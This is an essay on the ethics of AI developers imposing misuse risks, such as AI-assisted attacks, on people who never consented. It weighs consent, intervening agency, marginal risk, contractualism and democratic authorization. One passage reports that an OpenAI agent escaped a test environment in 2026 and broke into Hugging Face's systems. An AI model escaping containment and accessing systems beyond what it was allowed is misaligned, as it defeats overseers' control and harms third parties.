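Imagine a country of 340 million people, 100 million of whom use a certain model. All the figures here are invented. Releasing the model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 34,000 people at random. The expected number of deaths is the chance of the attack multiplied by the number it would kill:

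1/10,000 × 34,000 = 3.4 deaths a year

Because the attack kills at random, users and non-users die in proportion to their numbers.

| | Users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 240 million | 340 million |
| Deaths if the attack happens | 10,000 | 24,000 | 34,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Even if all 100 million users learned of the danger, understood it fully and agreed to it, their consent would cover at most the one expected death a year among themselves, not the other 2.4 among non-users. If the developer signed up another 200 million people, expected deaths among non-users would fall to 0.4 a year, but nobody would be safer, because the attack would be just as likely and would kill just as many people.

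The developer makes one decision for the whole country, and that decision carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 24,000 people who never agreed to it. A developer might reply that this risk is not serious because each person's chance of dying in the attack is only 1 in 100 million a year, far below many risks that people accept without thinking. But almost any disaster looks trivial when divided by a large enough population, and a company could repeat the reasoning for every new model it released.

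In nearly every year the attack kills nobody, and in a very rare year it kills 34,000 people. Someone who counts only expected deaths would treat this like a machine that kills three or four people every year. The encyclopedia's entry on risk notes that counting this way rules out extra caution about large disasters, even though many people think such caution is reasonable.

### "Nearly everyone is a user"

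If everyone used AI, there would be no non-users left to protect. This is plausible, because avoiding AI may soon be as hard as avoiding electricity. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and 60 percent read AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places in its search results.

Many people still avoid AI. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) found that 51 percent of American adults never use one, and that 77 percent of those aged 65 and over don't. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and 5 percent thought it very likely. Lack of interest was the most common reason, but 79 percent cited concern about their personal information. Worldwide, 17.8 percent of people of working age used AI in early 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global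 AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). An attacker can reach people in any of the countries that report covers, whether or not they use AI.

AI users are also not all customers of one company. The Next Web (2026) reported from the same Pew survey that 44 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT and 6 percent had used Claude. A person who has accepted only OpenAI's terms has agreed to nothing with Anthropic and is a non-user of its models. Reading an AI summary above search results is even weaker evidence of agreement than accepting a company's terms.

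Even if everyone used every AI model, using a model would not mean consenting to the risk that other people will use it to cause harm. Users have no part in other people's plans, just as a nurse has no part in a stranger's plan to attack her hospital, so they would have to agree to that risk separately.

### "Users accept the risk when they sign up"

A developer's terms of service could openly state that other customers will sometimes misuse the model, that the new user could be among the victims, and that accepting this risk is a condition of using the service. This would resemble the bargain among drivers, who each accept some danger from the others in return for the freedom to drive.

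Refusing the developer's terms would not reduce a person's danger. In the invented country, everyone faces a 1 in 100 million chance of dying in the attack, whether or not they sign up. Unlike a patient who avoids the risks of an operation by refusing it, a person who refuses the terms keeps the risk and loses the benefits of the model. Accepting the terms therefore shows only that people want the product, not that they think it is worth the danger. Kane describes a similar false choice in data privacy, where people can avoid data collection only by giving up smartphones and some contact with their communities.

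Even if such a clause were valid, it would bind only the people who accepted it. The 2.4 expected deaths a year would still be among people who had not accepted it.

### "The attacker imposes the risk"

A developer could instead deny that it imposes the risk, since the attacker decides to commit the crime. Dorf on Law's *When to Hold Businesses Accountable for the Bad Acts of their Customers?* (2021) gives the example of a burglar who buys an ordinary hammer and pliers from a hardware store. The buyer does not look suspicious, and it would seem absurd to blame the store for the burglaries that follow.

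The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a principle behind this reaction. The law normally relieves a person of criminal responsibility for a harm if someone else freely and knowingly steps in, either intending the harm or recklessly risking it. The principle is widely accepted but hard to defend. Bazargan-Forward (2016) recounts in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* that the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish found the origin of the underlying view "a bit mysterious".

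Bazargan-Forward argues that someone who carelessly enables a wrong can stay accountable even though the person who commits it does something worse. Suppose a construction worker leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks the neighbours' property. The worker should have known this might happen, so if the vandal escapes, the neighbours may demand compensation from the worker. The vandal has wronged both the neighbours and the worker, whose mistake the vandal turned into a contribution to a crime. The vandal therefore has greater liability, other things being equal. This explains why most people condemn attackers more than developers, without excusing the developers. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether the worker is less to blame than if the wind had moved the bulldozer.

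In the main example of *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023), Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells a violent man named Omar that Mouzone murdered Omar's partner, expecting Omar to take revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as blameworthy for the killing as if he had fired the gun himself. In either case, Stringer directly controls only a small movement of his tongue or finger, and he makes it intending and expecting Mouzone's death.

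Many philosophers disagree. Some hold Stringer responsible only for what he told Omar, or for the death but not for Omar's act of killing. Others would hold him responsible for the act only if Omar had been working for him or under his direction. The example also differs from the release of an AI model because developers do not want their customers to attack anyone. Blomberg finds it plausible, without arguing for it at length, that reckless or negligent people can share responsibility for another person's wrong, though with less than full blame.

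A developer's responsibility for misuse depends largely on how foreseeable the misuse is and what the developer could do about it. The Business Ethics Blog (2009) discusses dealers who sold military-grade guns to people known to supply Mexican cartels. It argues that a buyer's free choice no longer excuses the seller once the crime is fully predictable. An AI developer rarely knows which customer is a criminal, but a company with millions of customers can be almost certain that some are.

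A company that sells millions of hammers can be equally certain that some will be misused, so predictability alone cannot settle a seller's responsibility. A frontier model may let an unskilled person do what once took a team of experts, while a hammer gives a burglar little that a rock would not. A developer that runs a model on its own computers also keeps some control after the sale, unlike a hardware store, because it can filter requests and close accounts. Sellers of other dangerous goods can take precautions too. *Ethical Safeguards for Sales of Weaponizable Technology* describes how a start-up that made weaponizable drones sought help writing terms of sale to reduce misuse. Levente Szentkirályi, who teaches business ethics, argues that gun makers have a duty to prevent harm even when the causes of violence are uncertain, according to CU Boulder Today's *Do gun manufacturers have a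 duty to prevent violence?* (2025).

A company cannot foresee every harm its product might cause. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who builds an automated hacking agent with the best safeguards of its day. Later, somebody replaces the model inside it with a stronger one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. The philosopher Luciano Floridi would by default hold everyone who contributed to the harm fully responsible, whatever they intended. Happe and colleagues find it problematic to blame the toolmaker for something it could neither foresee nor prevent. This excuse is weaker for a developer that tested its own model, found that it could break into well-defended systems and then released it.

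Courts do not always treat a third party's crime as ending the supplier's responsibility. But the first premise does not depend on how anyone divides the blame afterwards. The worker has good reason to take the keys out of the bulldozer, even though any theft would be the vandal's crime. And if developers imposed no risk on anyone, they would not need their users to consent to any risk.

### "The same help is available elsewhere"

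Withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can use another that is just as useful. In that case, a developer can argue that releasing its model gives attackers no uplift and so imposes no risk. Moonshot made a version of this argument when it defended Kimi K3.1 Pro on the grounds that it stayed within what existing models could already do.

The argument is sound if the help really is available, but it is weaker when several developers use it at once. Suppose three companies in the invented country offer models that would serve the attacker equally well. If one company withdraws its model, expected deaths stay at 3.4 a year, so each company can truthfully say that its model makes no difference. But if all three withdraw their models, expected deaths fall to zero.

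Bazargan-Forward's account does not settle this case, because it covers only harms that would not have happened without the first person's act. Risk managers have no agreed method either. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some developers count only marginal risk, the risk their own model adds, and the problem of measuring how risk accumulates across the industry is unsolved.

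If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one available, every release can pass a test of marginal risk while the total danger keeps growing. So a developer that relies on this objection has to show what attackers could do without any of its models, including earlier ones. Showing that would reduce the risk it has to justify, but users' consent would still not help justify the risk that remains.

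### "Customers will discipline developers"

Customers might protect non-users without consenting on their behalf. Customers have families and neighbours who could be harmed, and businesses that buy AI do not want to be linked to a scandal. If enough customers left a reckless developer, it would have a financial reason to be more careful.

So far, worry has not kept people from using AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that chatbot use rose substantially since 2024, even though more adults expected AI to harm them than to help them. According to The Next Web, use rose from about a third of adults to half. 40 percent thought AI would be bad for society, and about two-thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. Pew changed the wording of its question about use, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

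This behaviour is rational, because a customer who cancels gives up a useful product but hardly changes the chance of an attack. Developers face a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down for safety bears the losses itself, while the benefits go to society at large. Even if the customers in the invented country acted together and considered every danger to themselves, they would be counting only 1.0 of the 3.4 expected deaths.

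Customers may also prefer looser safeguards. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request, so the company used an open-weight model instead, Happe and colleagues report. Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic lost some business because of the safeguard. Reputation can still restrain a developer when an attack is serious and investigators can trace it to a particular model, but by then the victims have already been harmed.

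### What disclosure can do for non-users

Telling users about a risk cannot justify imposing it on others, but warning the public can reduce that risk. People who know that a model writes convincing scam messages can call a relative to check before sending money. A hospital can strengthen its defences when it learns that attacks have become easier, though its patients benefit only if it acts.

The maintainers of widely used software are often best placed to act. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it limited public access to the model. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, identified 423 security fixes that month, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. One Firefox release contained 271 fixes that Mozilla credited to the model.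 People who had never heard of Mythos became safer when they updated Firefox.

Disclosure also helps non-users act politically. Voters and journalists cannot object to a danger they do not know about, and a legislator who wants to restrict a capability needs evidence that it exists. Published test results might also help an injured person show a court that the developer knew of the danger. This legal risk could give developers a reason to test less or publish vaguer results, unless the law requires both testing and disclosure.

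### When publishing a finding adds to the danger

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about how to announce a software flaw. Under full disclosure, they publish it to force the maker to act. Under responsible disclosure, they tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and publish later. Full disclosure warns everyone at once, including attackers. Responsible disclosure protects users while the maker works on the repair, but it leaves them unaware of the flaw, and a slow maker may leave them exposed for months.

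Delaying publication makes sense when there is a particular flaw to repair. Happe and colleagues argue that it is almost unworkable for general-purpose hacking agents, which can look for flaws in whatever system the user chooses. An agent's makers cannot warn every possible target, and no single repair would make the agent safe to publish. Happe and colleagues therefore suggest that review boards assess especially dangerous security models before publication. If a model could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, researchers should test it in isolation and not release it openly.

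A developer can often warn people without providing instructions. It might publish that a model can break into a certain kind of system, but give the method only to the people who maintain those systems. The case for publishing the method is stronger if attackers already know it or if defenders can repair the flaw quickly. It is much weaker if the finding concerns a pathogen with no vaccine, because no comparable fix can protect the people at risk.

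Even a private report takes up the recipient's time. In early 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a networking tool used by billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after AI-generated reports overwhelmed them. In 2025, 5 percent of reports identified a real problem, down from a long-term rate of 15 percent. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers now spend several hours a day on good ones.

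## Asking everyone at risk, and the substitutes for asking

If users cannot consent for non-users, a developer could ask the non-users themselves. It would explain the model and its dangers to everyone an attacker might harm, and release the model only if they all agreed. This would give non-users the same protection patients have before surgery, but most philosophers who write about risk think it is unworkable and look for a substitute.

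### Why universal consent fails

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, sees three obstacles to getting informed consent from whole groups. One is that nobody can say exactly who belongs to the group. A surgeon knows who the patient is, but an attacker with an AI model could harm anyone, in any country, who depends on a hospital, a bank or a power company.

Another obstacle is that requiring consent gives every person a veto. In medicine, one patient decides about one body, and "there are no masses in the medical arena" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The invented country described earlier has 240 million non-users. If one in a million refused, any one of those 240 people could stop the release. Steel made the same objection to vetoes over medical research. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) calls the result of giving everyone a veto "a society of stalemates".

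The third obstacle, to which Hansson gives most weight, is that consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal. By the time a developer could ask the public about a model, it has already chosen the training data and the filters, and perhaps decided to publish the weights. Some people who would refuse the model as it stands might accept it with a stricter biology filter, or if hospitals and software maintainers got it six months before anyone else, but they can't express this by answering yes or no. Outsiders might also have wanted a say in Moonshot's data cuts for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

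### Consent to other technologies

Other writers have tried to extend informed consent to technology anyway. In the 1990s the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette wrote about consent to the disposal of nuclear waste, which will endanger people not yet born. *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) reports that she later argued that governments should help citizens exercise a right to consent to the risks of nanomaterials. These are substances engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre, and scientists still disagree about how dangerous they are.

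Spruit and colleagues think informed consent is possible despite this uncertainty. Volunteers in drug trials also face unknown dangers, and researchers must tell them what is not known as part of obtaining their consent. Spruit and colleagues limit their proposal to people who buy or work with nanomaterials, however, because other exposure is often collective. Even for buyers and workers, they think the validity of consent depends on the relationship between whoever imposes the risk and whoever bears it, including how dependent one is on the other and whether they share interests. An AI developer has such relationships with its customers and staff but not with most non-users, so it has no natural occasion to explain the risk to non-users or hear their refusal.

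Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, compares the two fields more broadly. Patients accept the basic assumptions of medicine by going to a doctor and seldom dispute its aim, whereas people often dispute the aims of a new technology. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for instance, said the older network was good enough for messages and the new one served only "addicted consumers". Experts who estimate a technology's risks must also make assumptions about how people will use it, and outsiders may reasonably question these. Estimates of AI misuse likewise depend on guesses about how many criminals will try to use AI.

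Asveld concludes that consent to technology requires wider debate than medical consent, and should give each individual a less decisive say. In the European public assessments Asveld describes, ordinary people learn about a technology and give an opinion, but experts and officials need not follow it. A patient's refusal is binding, so this is a large concession, and the result is closer to consultation than to consent.

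### The problem of paralysis

Nozick's question about slight chances of violating a right leads to a deeper difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk, so a right against all risks without consent would forbid ordinary life. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) gives an example in which even going to sleep puts someone at risk, because you may miss a telemarketer's call, and the telemarketer may then go home early and be struck by lightning.

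An AI developer can therefore reply that the absence of consent proves little by itself. The right must have exceptions, but it is hard to find a principle that allows driving and sleeping without also allowing everything else.

One idea is to allow risks below a set probability. *Risk Ethics* observes that most people would condemn driving with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian but accept a chance of 1 in 1 billion. But Nozick saw difficulty in setting such a limit, and a fixed limit would also ignore what the risk is for. An ambulance driver, for example, may reasonably take a risk that would be outrageous in a street race.

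*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* also examines the idea, which Nozick explored, that people may infringe others' rights if they compensate them. But money cannot bring back a patient who has died. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that imposing a risk of reparable harm is wrong if the harm would exceed what anyone could realistically repair.

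Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, qualifies the right from the start. People have a right not to be exposed to relevant harm without sufficient reason, but they also have a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. A general ban on some risks would restrict people's freedom too much, while a general permission for others would do too much damage to the well-being of the people exposed, so anyone who imposes a risk of the second kind needs a specific justification. Publishing the weights of a model that can break into well-defended systems seems to belong in this second group, since few people need the freedom to do this to lead their own lives.

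Hansson calls the search for conditions that override the right the exemption problem. The substitutes for consent are attempts to solve it.

### Tacit consent

People can consent without saying so. A passenger who gets into a taxi, for example, agrees to pay the fare. John Locke thought that anyone who owned land in a country, or merely travelled on its roads, tacitly consented to obey its government. By similar reasoning, people who use a modern society's electricity, hospitals and online banks might tacitly accept the risks of its technology, including AI.

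David Hume replied to this kind of argument in 1748. He compared the poor, who could not afford to emigrate, to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, because his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Hume's objection is stronger for AI. Someone who dislikes a government can sometimes move abroad, but an attacker using AI can reach victims in other countries, and a person who gives up computers still needs a hospital that uses them.

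Silence can amount to consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes a plan and asks for objections, those who say nothing have agreed to it. They heard the question, had time to answer, and could have objected without much trouble and with some effect. A developer that publishes a safety report on the day of release has not asked non-users any such question.

Governments could create better conditions for tacit consent. They might announce planned AI releases, give people several months to object, and require an official to respond to serious objections by changing or refusing the plan. Silence would then be some evidence of consent, although many people would still not know about the plan. Most of the legitimacy would come from the official's power to refuse rather than from people's silence.

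### Acceptance inferred from behaviour

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour which risks they accept. He compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their monetary benefits. The method, known as revealed preferences, assumes that accident records reflect settled choices and that those choices will last long enough to guide later decisions.

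Otway and Cohen (1975) summarize Starr's results in *Revealed Preferences*. The public appeared to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk it would accept also seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr also suggested that people use the danger of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

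The ratio of 1,000 would be useful if it were sound. Suppose that AI users willingly accept a yearly chance of death of 1 in 100,000 for the benefits of a model. A developer could then impose a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million on non-users who benefit equally. Each person in the invented country faces that same risk, so the release would pass this test.

But the relationships did not hold when Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with the same data. They found that acceptable risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary risks and about the sixth power for involuntary risks. The two curves cross, so no single ratio separates them. The involuntary curve was also based on only four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards.

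The other evidence was equally fragile. Starr had found the third-power relationship in miners' wages, but it became roughly a straight line once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American, but another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen noted that Starr had stated suitable caveats, which people citing the work often left out. They still thought that control over a risk and the ability to avoid it play an important part in whether people accept it.

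Even with better data, people's behaviour would be an uncertain guide to which risks they accept. People respond to the risks they perceive, often with poor information, and they have other reasons for acting as they do. For example, Americans' participation in car travel rose about sevenfold as cars became safer, but their disposable income also rose about fourfold.

With AI, there is hardly any behaviour to study, because non-users can do little to change their exposure. Someone who buys insurance against identity theft probably wants to be safer, but someone who doesn't may accept the risk, be unable to afford protection, feel resigned or not know about the risk. Starr's method would work better if people had decades of experience with AI attacks and a real choice about exposure. For example, if some hospitals charged more to keep their systems out of attackers' reach, patients' choices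 between hospitals would be informative. But those choices would still show only how much risk patients tolerate at the prices on offer, which may be more than others are entitled to impose on them.

### Total benefit and total harm

Another approach is to give up on consent and accept a risk if its benefits outweigh its harms, after multiplying each by its probability and adding them up for everyone. Professional risk analysts usually reason this way. Morgan-Knapp reports that the American government has done so since Ronald Reagan, whose executive order told federal agencies to maximize the net benefits to society. Bill Clinton and Barack Obama reaffirmed the approach.

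This method has advantages for non-users because it counts their losses as fully as anyone else's, which a market does not. It also counts the harm of going without a technology. Suppose the developer in the invented country withheld its model, attackers used a foreign one instead, and software maintainers lost their best tool for finding flaws. If the attackers' extra successes caused five expected deaths a year, releasing the model, which would cause 3.4, would save lives overall. A model that helped scientists develop a new antibiotic might save many more. These facts would justify a release better than any argument about what users had agreed to.

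Hansson explains that adding up expected harms works well when there are many accidents, because chance evens out. If a region expects 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, about 100 more people will die each year if belts are optional. Chance does not even out for a single rare event. Suppose one option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first has fewer expected deaths, but nobody can know that choosing it will save anyone, and it could kill far more people.

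Governments can reply that they make thousands of decisions about risk and will lose fewer lives if they apply the same rule to all of them. Hansson accepts this up to a point. Some disasters, such as nuclear war, are so large that no number of good decisions elsewhere could offset them, and a pandemic from an engineered virus might be another.

Adding up benefits also ignores who receives them. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop it but would have a 90 percent chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, yet a rational manager might refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman. AI usually poses a tiny risk to each of millions of people instead, so there may be no one in the repairman's position.

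Hansson's example of a polluting plant in Sweden is more relevant. The country as a whole gains from the plant, but the neighbours bear all the health risks and receive a small share of the money. Similarly, a model that saved ten users a year would pass the test of total benefit even if it killed 2.4 non-users and gave other non-users nothing. This objection to relying on total benefit weakens as more of the benefits reach non-users. For example, a model whose main effect was to repair the software in every hospital would benefit users and non-users alike. A developer that relies on such benefits needs evidence that they will reach non-users, not just evidence that the total is large.

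### What people would agree to

Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient who would have agreed if awake. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and some use it to justify the rules of a whole society. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know who they would be, so that nobody could favour their own position. A developer might argue that people would agree to the release of its model if they did not know whether they would be programmers, retirees or hospital patients.

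Hansson doubts that such people would agree on a rule for taking risks. Rawls thought they would be cautious and make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would weigh every position by its probability, which leads back to something close to comparing total benefit and harm. Even Rawls's cautious rule does not settle whether to release a model, because the worst-off person may die either way, in an attack if the model is released or of a disease it would have helped to cure if it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on risk adds that not knowing who you are is very different from real-life uncertainty, where people often have some information about probabilities.

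T. M. Scanlon's version, contractualism, relies less on an imaginary choice. It holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between killing Bob and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so the ten million cannot add their complaints together. Bob's objection to dying is far stronger than any one person's objection to discomfort, so killing him is wrong.

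Contractualism protects non-users better than adding up total benefits does, because under it the convenience of 100 million users could never outweigh a death. But a developer raises the chance that someone, somewhere, will die, rather than choosing to kill a particular person, and contractualists disagree about how to treat that difference.

### Judging a risk before or after the victims are known

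In an example Endörfer discusses, parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes and injure people on the ground. Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies, loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people share his situation, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will be hurt. Like a non-user of AI, Jeb bears a risk from a technology that other people enjoy.

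Johann Frick, Rahul Kumar and others judge the risk before anyone knows who the victims will be, a position called ex ante contractualism. Each person under the flight path can object only to a one in a million chance of injury. Travellers would lose much more if nobody could fly, so the people under the flight path cannot reasonably reject air travel. Kumar adds that airlines must take due care and that anyone they injure must have a claim to compensation.

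Sophia Reibetanz defends the opposing view, ex post contractualism. If someone is bound to lose an arm, that person can object to the full loss, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. No traveller has as strong an objection to staying at home, so this view seems to forbid air travel. Elizabeth Ashford objects that the view would also forbid much of ordinary life.

Aaron James describes the resulting dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists judge by outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policy, but if they judge by expectations, it is unclear how their view differs from cost-benefit analysis.

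An AI release passes the ex ante test easily if the risk is as small as in the invented country. American regulators value small reductions in the risk of death at roughly $10 million per life saved. At that rate, a 1 in 100 million chance of death is equivalent to each person losing about 10 cents a year. Almost any user would lose more than that without the model, so non-users could not reasonably reject the release even if they gained nothing from it.

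The result depends heavily on the probabilities. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent over five years. If such a catastrophe killed a million people at random out of eight billion, each person's risk would be about 1 in 190,000 a year, worth more than $50 a year. That risk comes from all developers' models combined, and a catastrophe might destroy money instead of lives. But the risk is over 500 times the one in the invented country, and some non-users may well gain less than $50 a year from AI.

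Endörfer thinks the ex post test should apply in full only to foreseeable harms, meaning those that at least one person is almost certain to suffer. As a rough guide, a harm is foreseeable if each of n people has about a 1 in n chance of suffering it. This guide works when accidents strike people separately, as falling debris does, but not for a single AI-assisted attack that could kill thousands at once. The table compares the attack in the invented country with a second invented danger, in which criminals use the model to disrupt hospitals and patients die one at a time.

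| | One rare disaster | Scattered hospital attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly chance of death | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Chance that anyone dies in a given year | 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

An ex ante contractualist would treat the two dangers alike, and so would someone who counted expected deaths. An ex post contractualist would give full weight to the scattered deaths, because somebody will almost certainly die, but might discount the disaster because it will probably never happen. That weighting seems backwards to anyone who fears the disaster more.

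The result also depends on how many releases one considers together. If 50 models each added a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster every year for 20 years, the total chance would be almost 10 percent. Endörfer notes that philosophers disagree about how to discount unforeseeable harms. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex ante and ex post contractualism*, proposes combining the two views to account for both the victims' full losses and how likely those losses are.

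A developer may add that it intends none of these deaths. In *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), James Lenman considers why people might reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody could reasonably accept if inflicted directly. It is hard to say what "directly" means, because the traditional view that intended harms matter more than merely foreseen ones is hard to defend. If that view is wrong, a developer that foresees deaths in hospitals cannot excuse itself just by saying it did not intend them.

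Morgan-Knapp's first conclusion is a stricter ex ante test, under which governments should allow risky activities only if nobody can expect to be worse off. Suppose a factory's pollution gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, so about two will die, but each person can expect to gain more from the factory than they lose. None of them can reasonably object. Gas drilling is different, because some residents near the wells bear the risks without owning land that a gas company would pay to use.

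To pass this test, an AI developer would have to look for the likely losers, such as the patients of a small clinic with old software. It could give clinics early access to the model, pay for repairs to their systems, and publish the weights only after the repairs were finished. If patients then expected to be safer than before the release, they would have no objection of this kind. But somebody can expect to lose from almost any industry, so a strict version of the test brings back the problem of paralysis. Morgan-Knapp therefore considers whether to judge whole systems of risk instead of single activities.

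### Fair exchange of risks

Morgan-Knapp credits the legal scholar George Fletcher with pioneering this idea in 1972. Fletcher was writing about who should pay for accidents, and argued that people have a claim when someone exposes them to a greater risk than they impose in return. Two pilots flying near each other pose similar risks to each other, but a pilot flying over a house endangers people inside who pose no such risk to the pilot. By this standard, non-users of AI are like the people in the house, because nothing they ordinarily do exposes a developer to a comparable danger.

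Hansson suggests that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. A rule that nobody may face a risk without a greater personal benefit would prohibit most driving, since pedestrians don't benefit from the strangers' journeys that endanger them. The reciprocity among drivers described earlier would allow some driving, but it doesn't cover people who trade different risks. For example, one person may live near a factory and buy products from another far away, while someone near the second factory buys products from the first.

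Hansson also requires the system to be equitable, which means that everyone who bears the risks gets a fair share of the benefits. A system can work to everyone's advantage without meeting this requirement, for example if a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. A company cannot meet the requirement just by showing that a risk is worth taking overall. In Hansson's example, it must give sufficient reasons for exposing Ms. Smith in particular.

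Suppose Ms. Smith, a retired teacher, has never used a chatbot. She drives a car, uses electricity from a distant power station, and takes medicines that were tested on volunteers, so she already benefits from risks that other people bear. AI could be part of the same exchange if it helped her doctors or made her browser safer, as Claude Mythos did for Firefox users. The exchange would be less fair if the benefits went mainly to paying customers, or if people in countries with little access to AI faced the same attacks with weaker defences. Also, no ordinary driver can kill 34,000 people, so she probably doesn't impose a comparable risk in return.

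The idea of a social system can make the test too easy to pass. A developer could justify any release by saying that AI is part of modern technology as a whole, which has made almost everyone better off. Morgan-Knapp makes a related point about energy: a person who would lose from nearby gas drilling may still prefer it to a world without large-scale energy extraction. A more demanding test would compare the system that includes the model with the same system without it, or with a safer version. If Ms. Smith would get nearly the same benefits from a model with stricter filters, the advantages of technology in general are a poor reason for exposing her to the one with looser filters.

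In 2013 Hansson proposed a fuller criterion, which Morgan-Knapp quotes. It requires that the practice persistently seek justice and work to the person's advantage, and that she accept it by making use of its advantages. Morgan-Knapp asks how much justice-seeking is enough and who must do it. The acceptance condition also raises the problem of tacit consent again, because Ms. Smith can hardly register an objection to AI by refusing to update her browser.

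Hansson's criterion also requires that the person have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify the risk. This cannot be a veto, since giving everyone a veto would destroy the benefits, but it is more influence than Ms. Smith has when a company decides alone. Citizens who vote on rules for all developers come closer to having it, because each has some say in the rules but cannot block them alone.

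## Democratic authorization as a source of legitimacy

Suppose a country votes on whether developers may publish the weights of models that can break into well-defended systems. Ms. Smith, the retired teacher who has never used a chatbot, votes no, but 60 percent of voters say yes. She had a say but did not consent, just as a patient doesn't consent to surgery when most of the ward favors it. The majority can't waive her claims if only she can waive them.

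Democratic authorization is approval of a risk by a public body that is accountable to the people exposed to it, through a procedure that could have ended in refusal. Most of its defenders accept that it is not a form of consent, but they think a fair procedure among equals can bind people who voted against the result.

### Why a vote might bind the people who lost it

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people who live together need common rules but disagree about what the rules should be. Drivers need one speed limit, for example, though some would set it higher than others. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argues that majority voting respects everyone because it gives each person's view equal weight. Requiring unanimity would favour whoever liked the existing arrangement, since a single refusal would keep it in place.

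In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on equality. He argues that people make mistakes about justice, often in their own favour, so nobody can expect everyone else to defer to them. Citizens who give each person an equal say treat one another as equals in a way that everyone can see. A citizen who ignored the result of a vote would be putting her judgment above her neighbours'.

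In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to make better decisions than chance. He thinks an equal say is not enough to give them authority, because tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally. He compares democratic procedures to juries, whose verdicts bind people even though juries sometimes make mistakes. Estlund also doubts that refusing consent always has an effect. For example, a flight attendant might tell an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. If refusing is wrong, Estlund argues, the refusal doesn't release the passenger from the attendant's authority.

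These theories mainly explain why people should obey the law, whereas the vote on AI exposes Ms. Smith to a danger without requiring her to do anything. But laws also settle what people owe one another. Reasonable people disagree about whether imposing a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of death wrongs anyone. If a fair procedure sets a limit, a developer that stays within it has a justification beyond its own opinion that the risk is worth taking. The argument is much weaker for a risk that no reasonable person would think acceptable.

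### The anarchist answer

Robert Paul Wolff rejects this reasoning in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He thinks people have a duty to decide for themselves what is right, and give up this duty if they obey a law merely because it is the law. In a direct democracy that required unanimity, people would obey only laws they had chosen, but under majority rule the losers obey laws that others chose.

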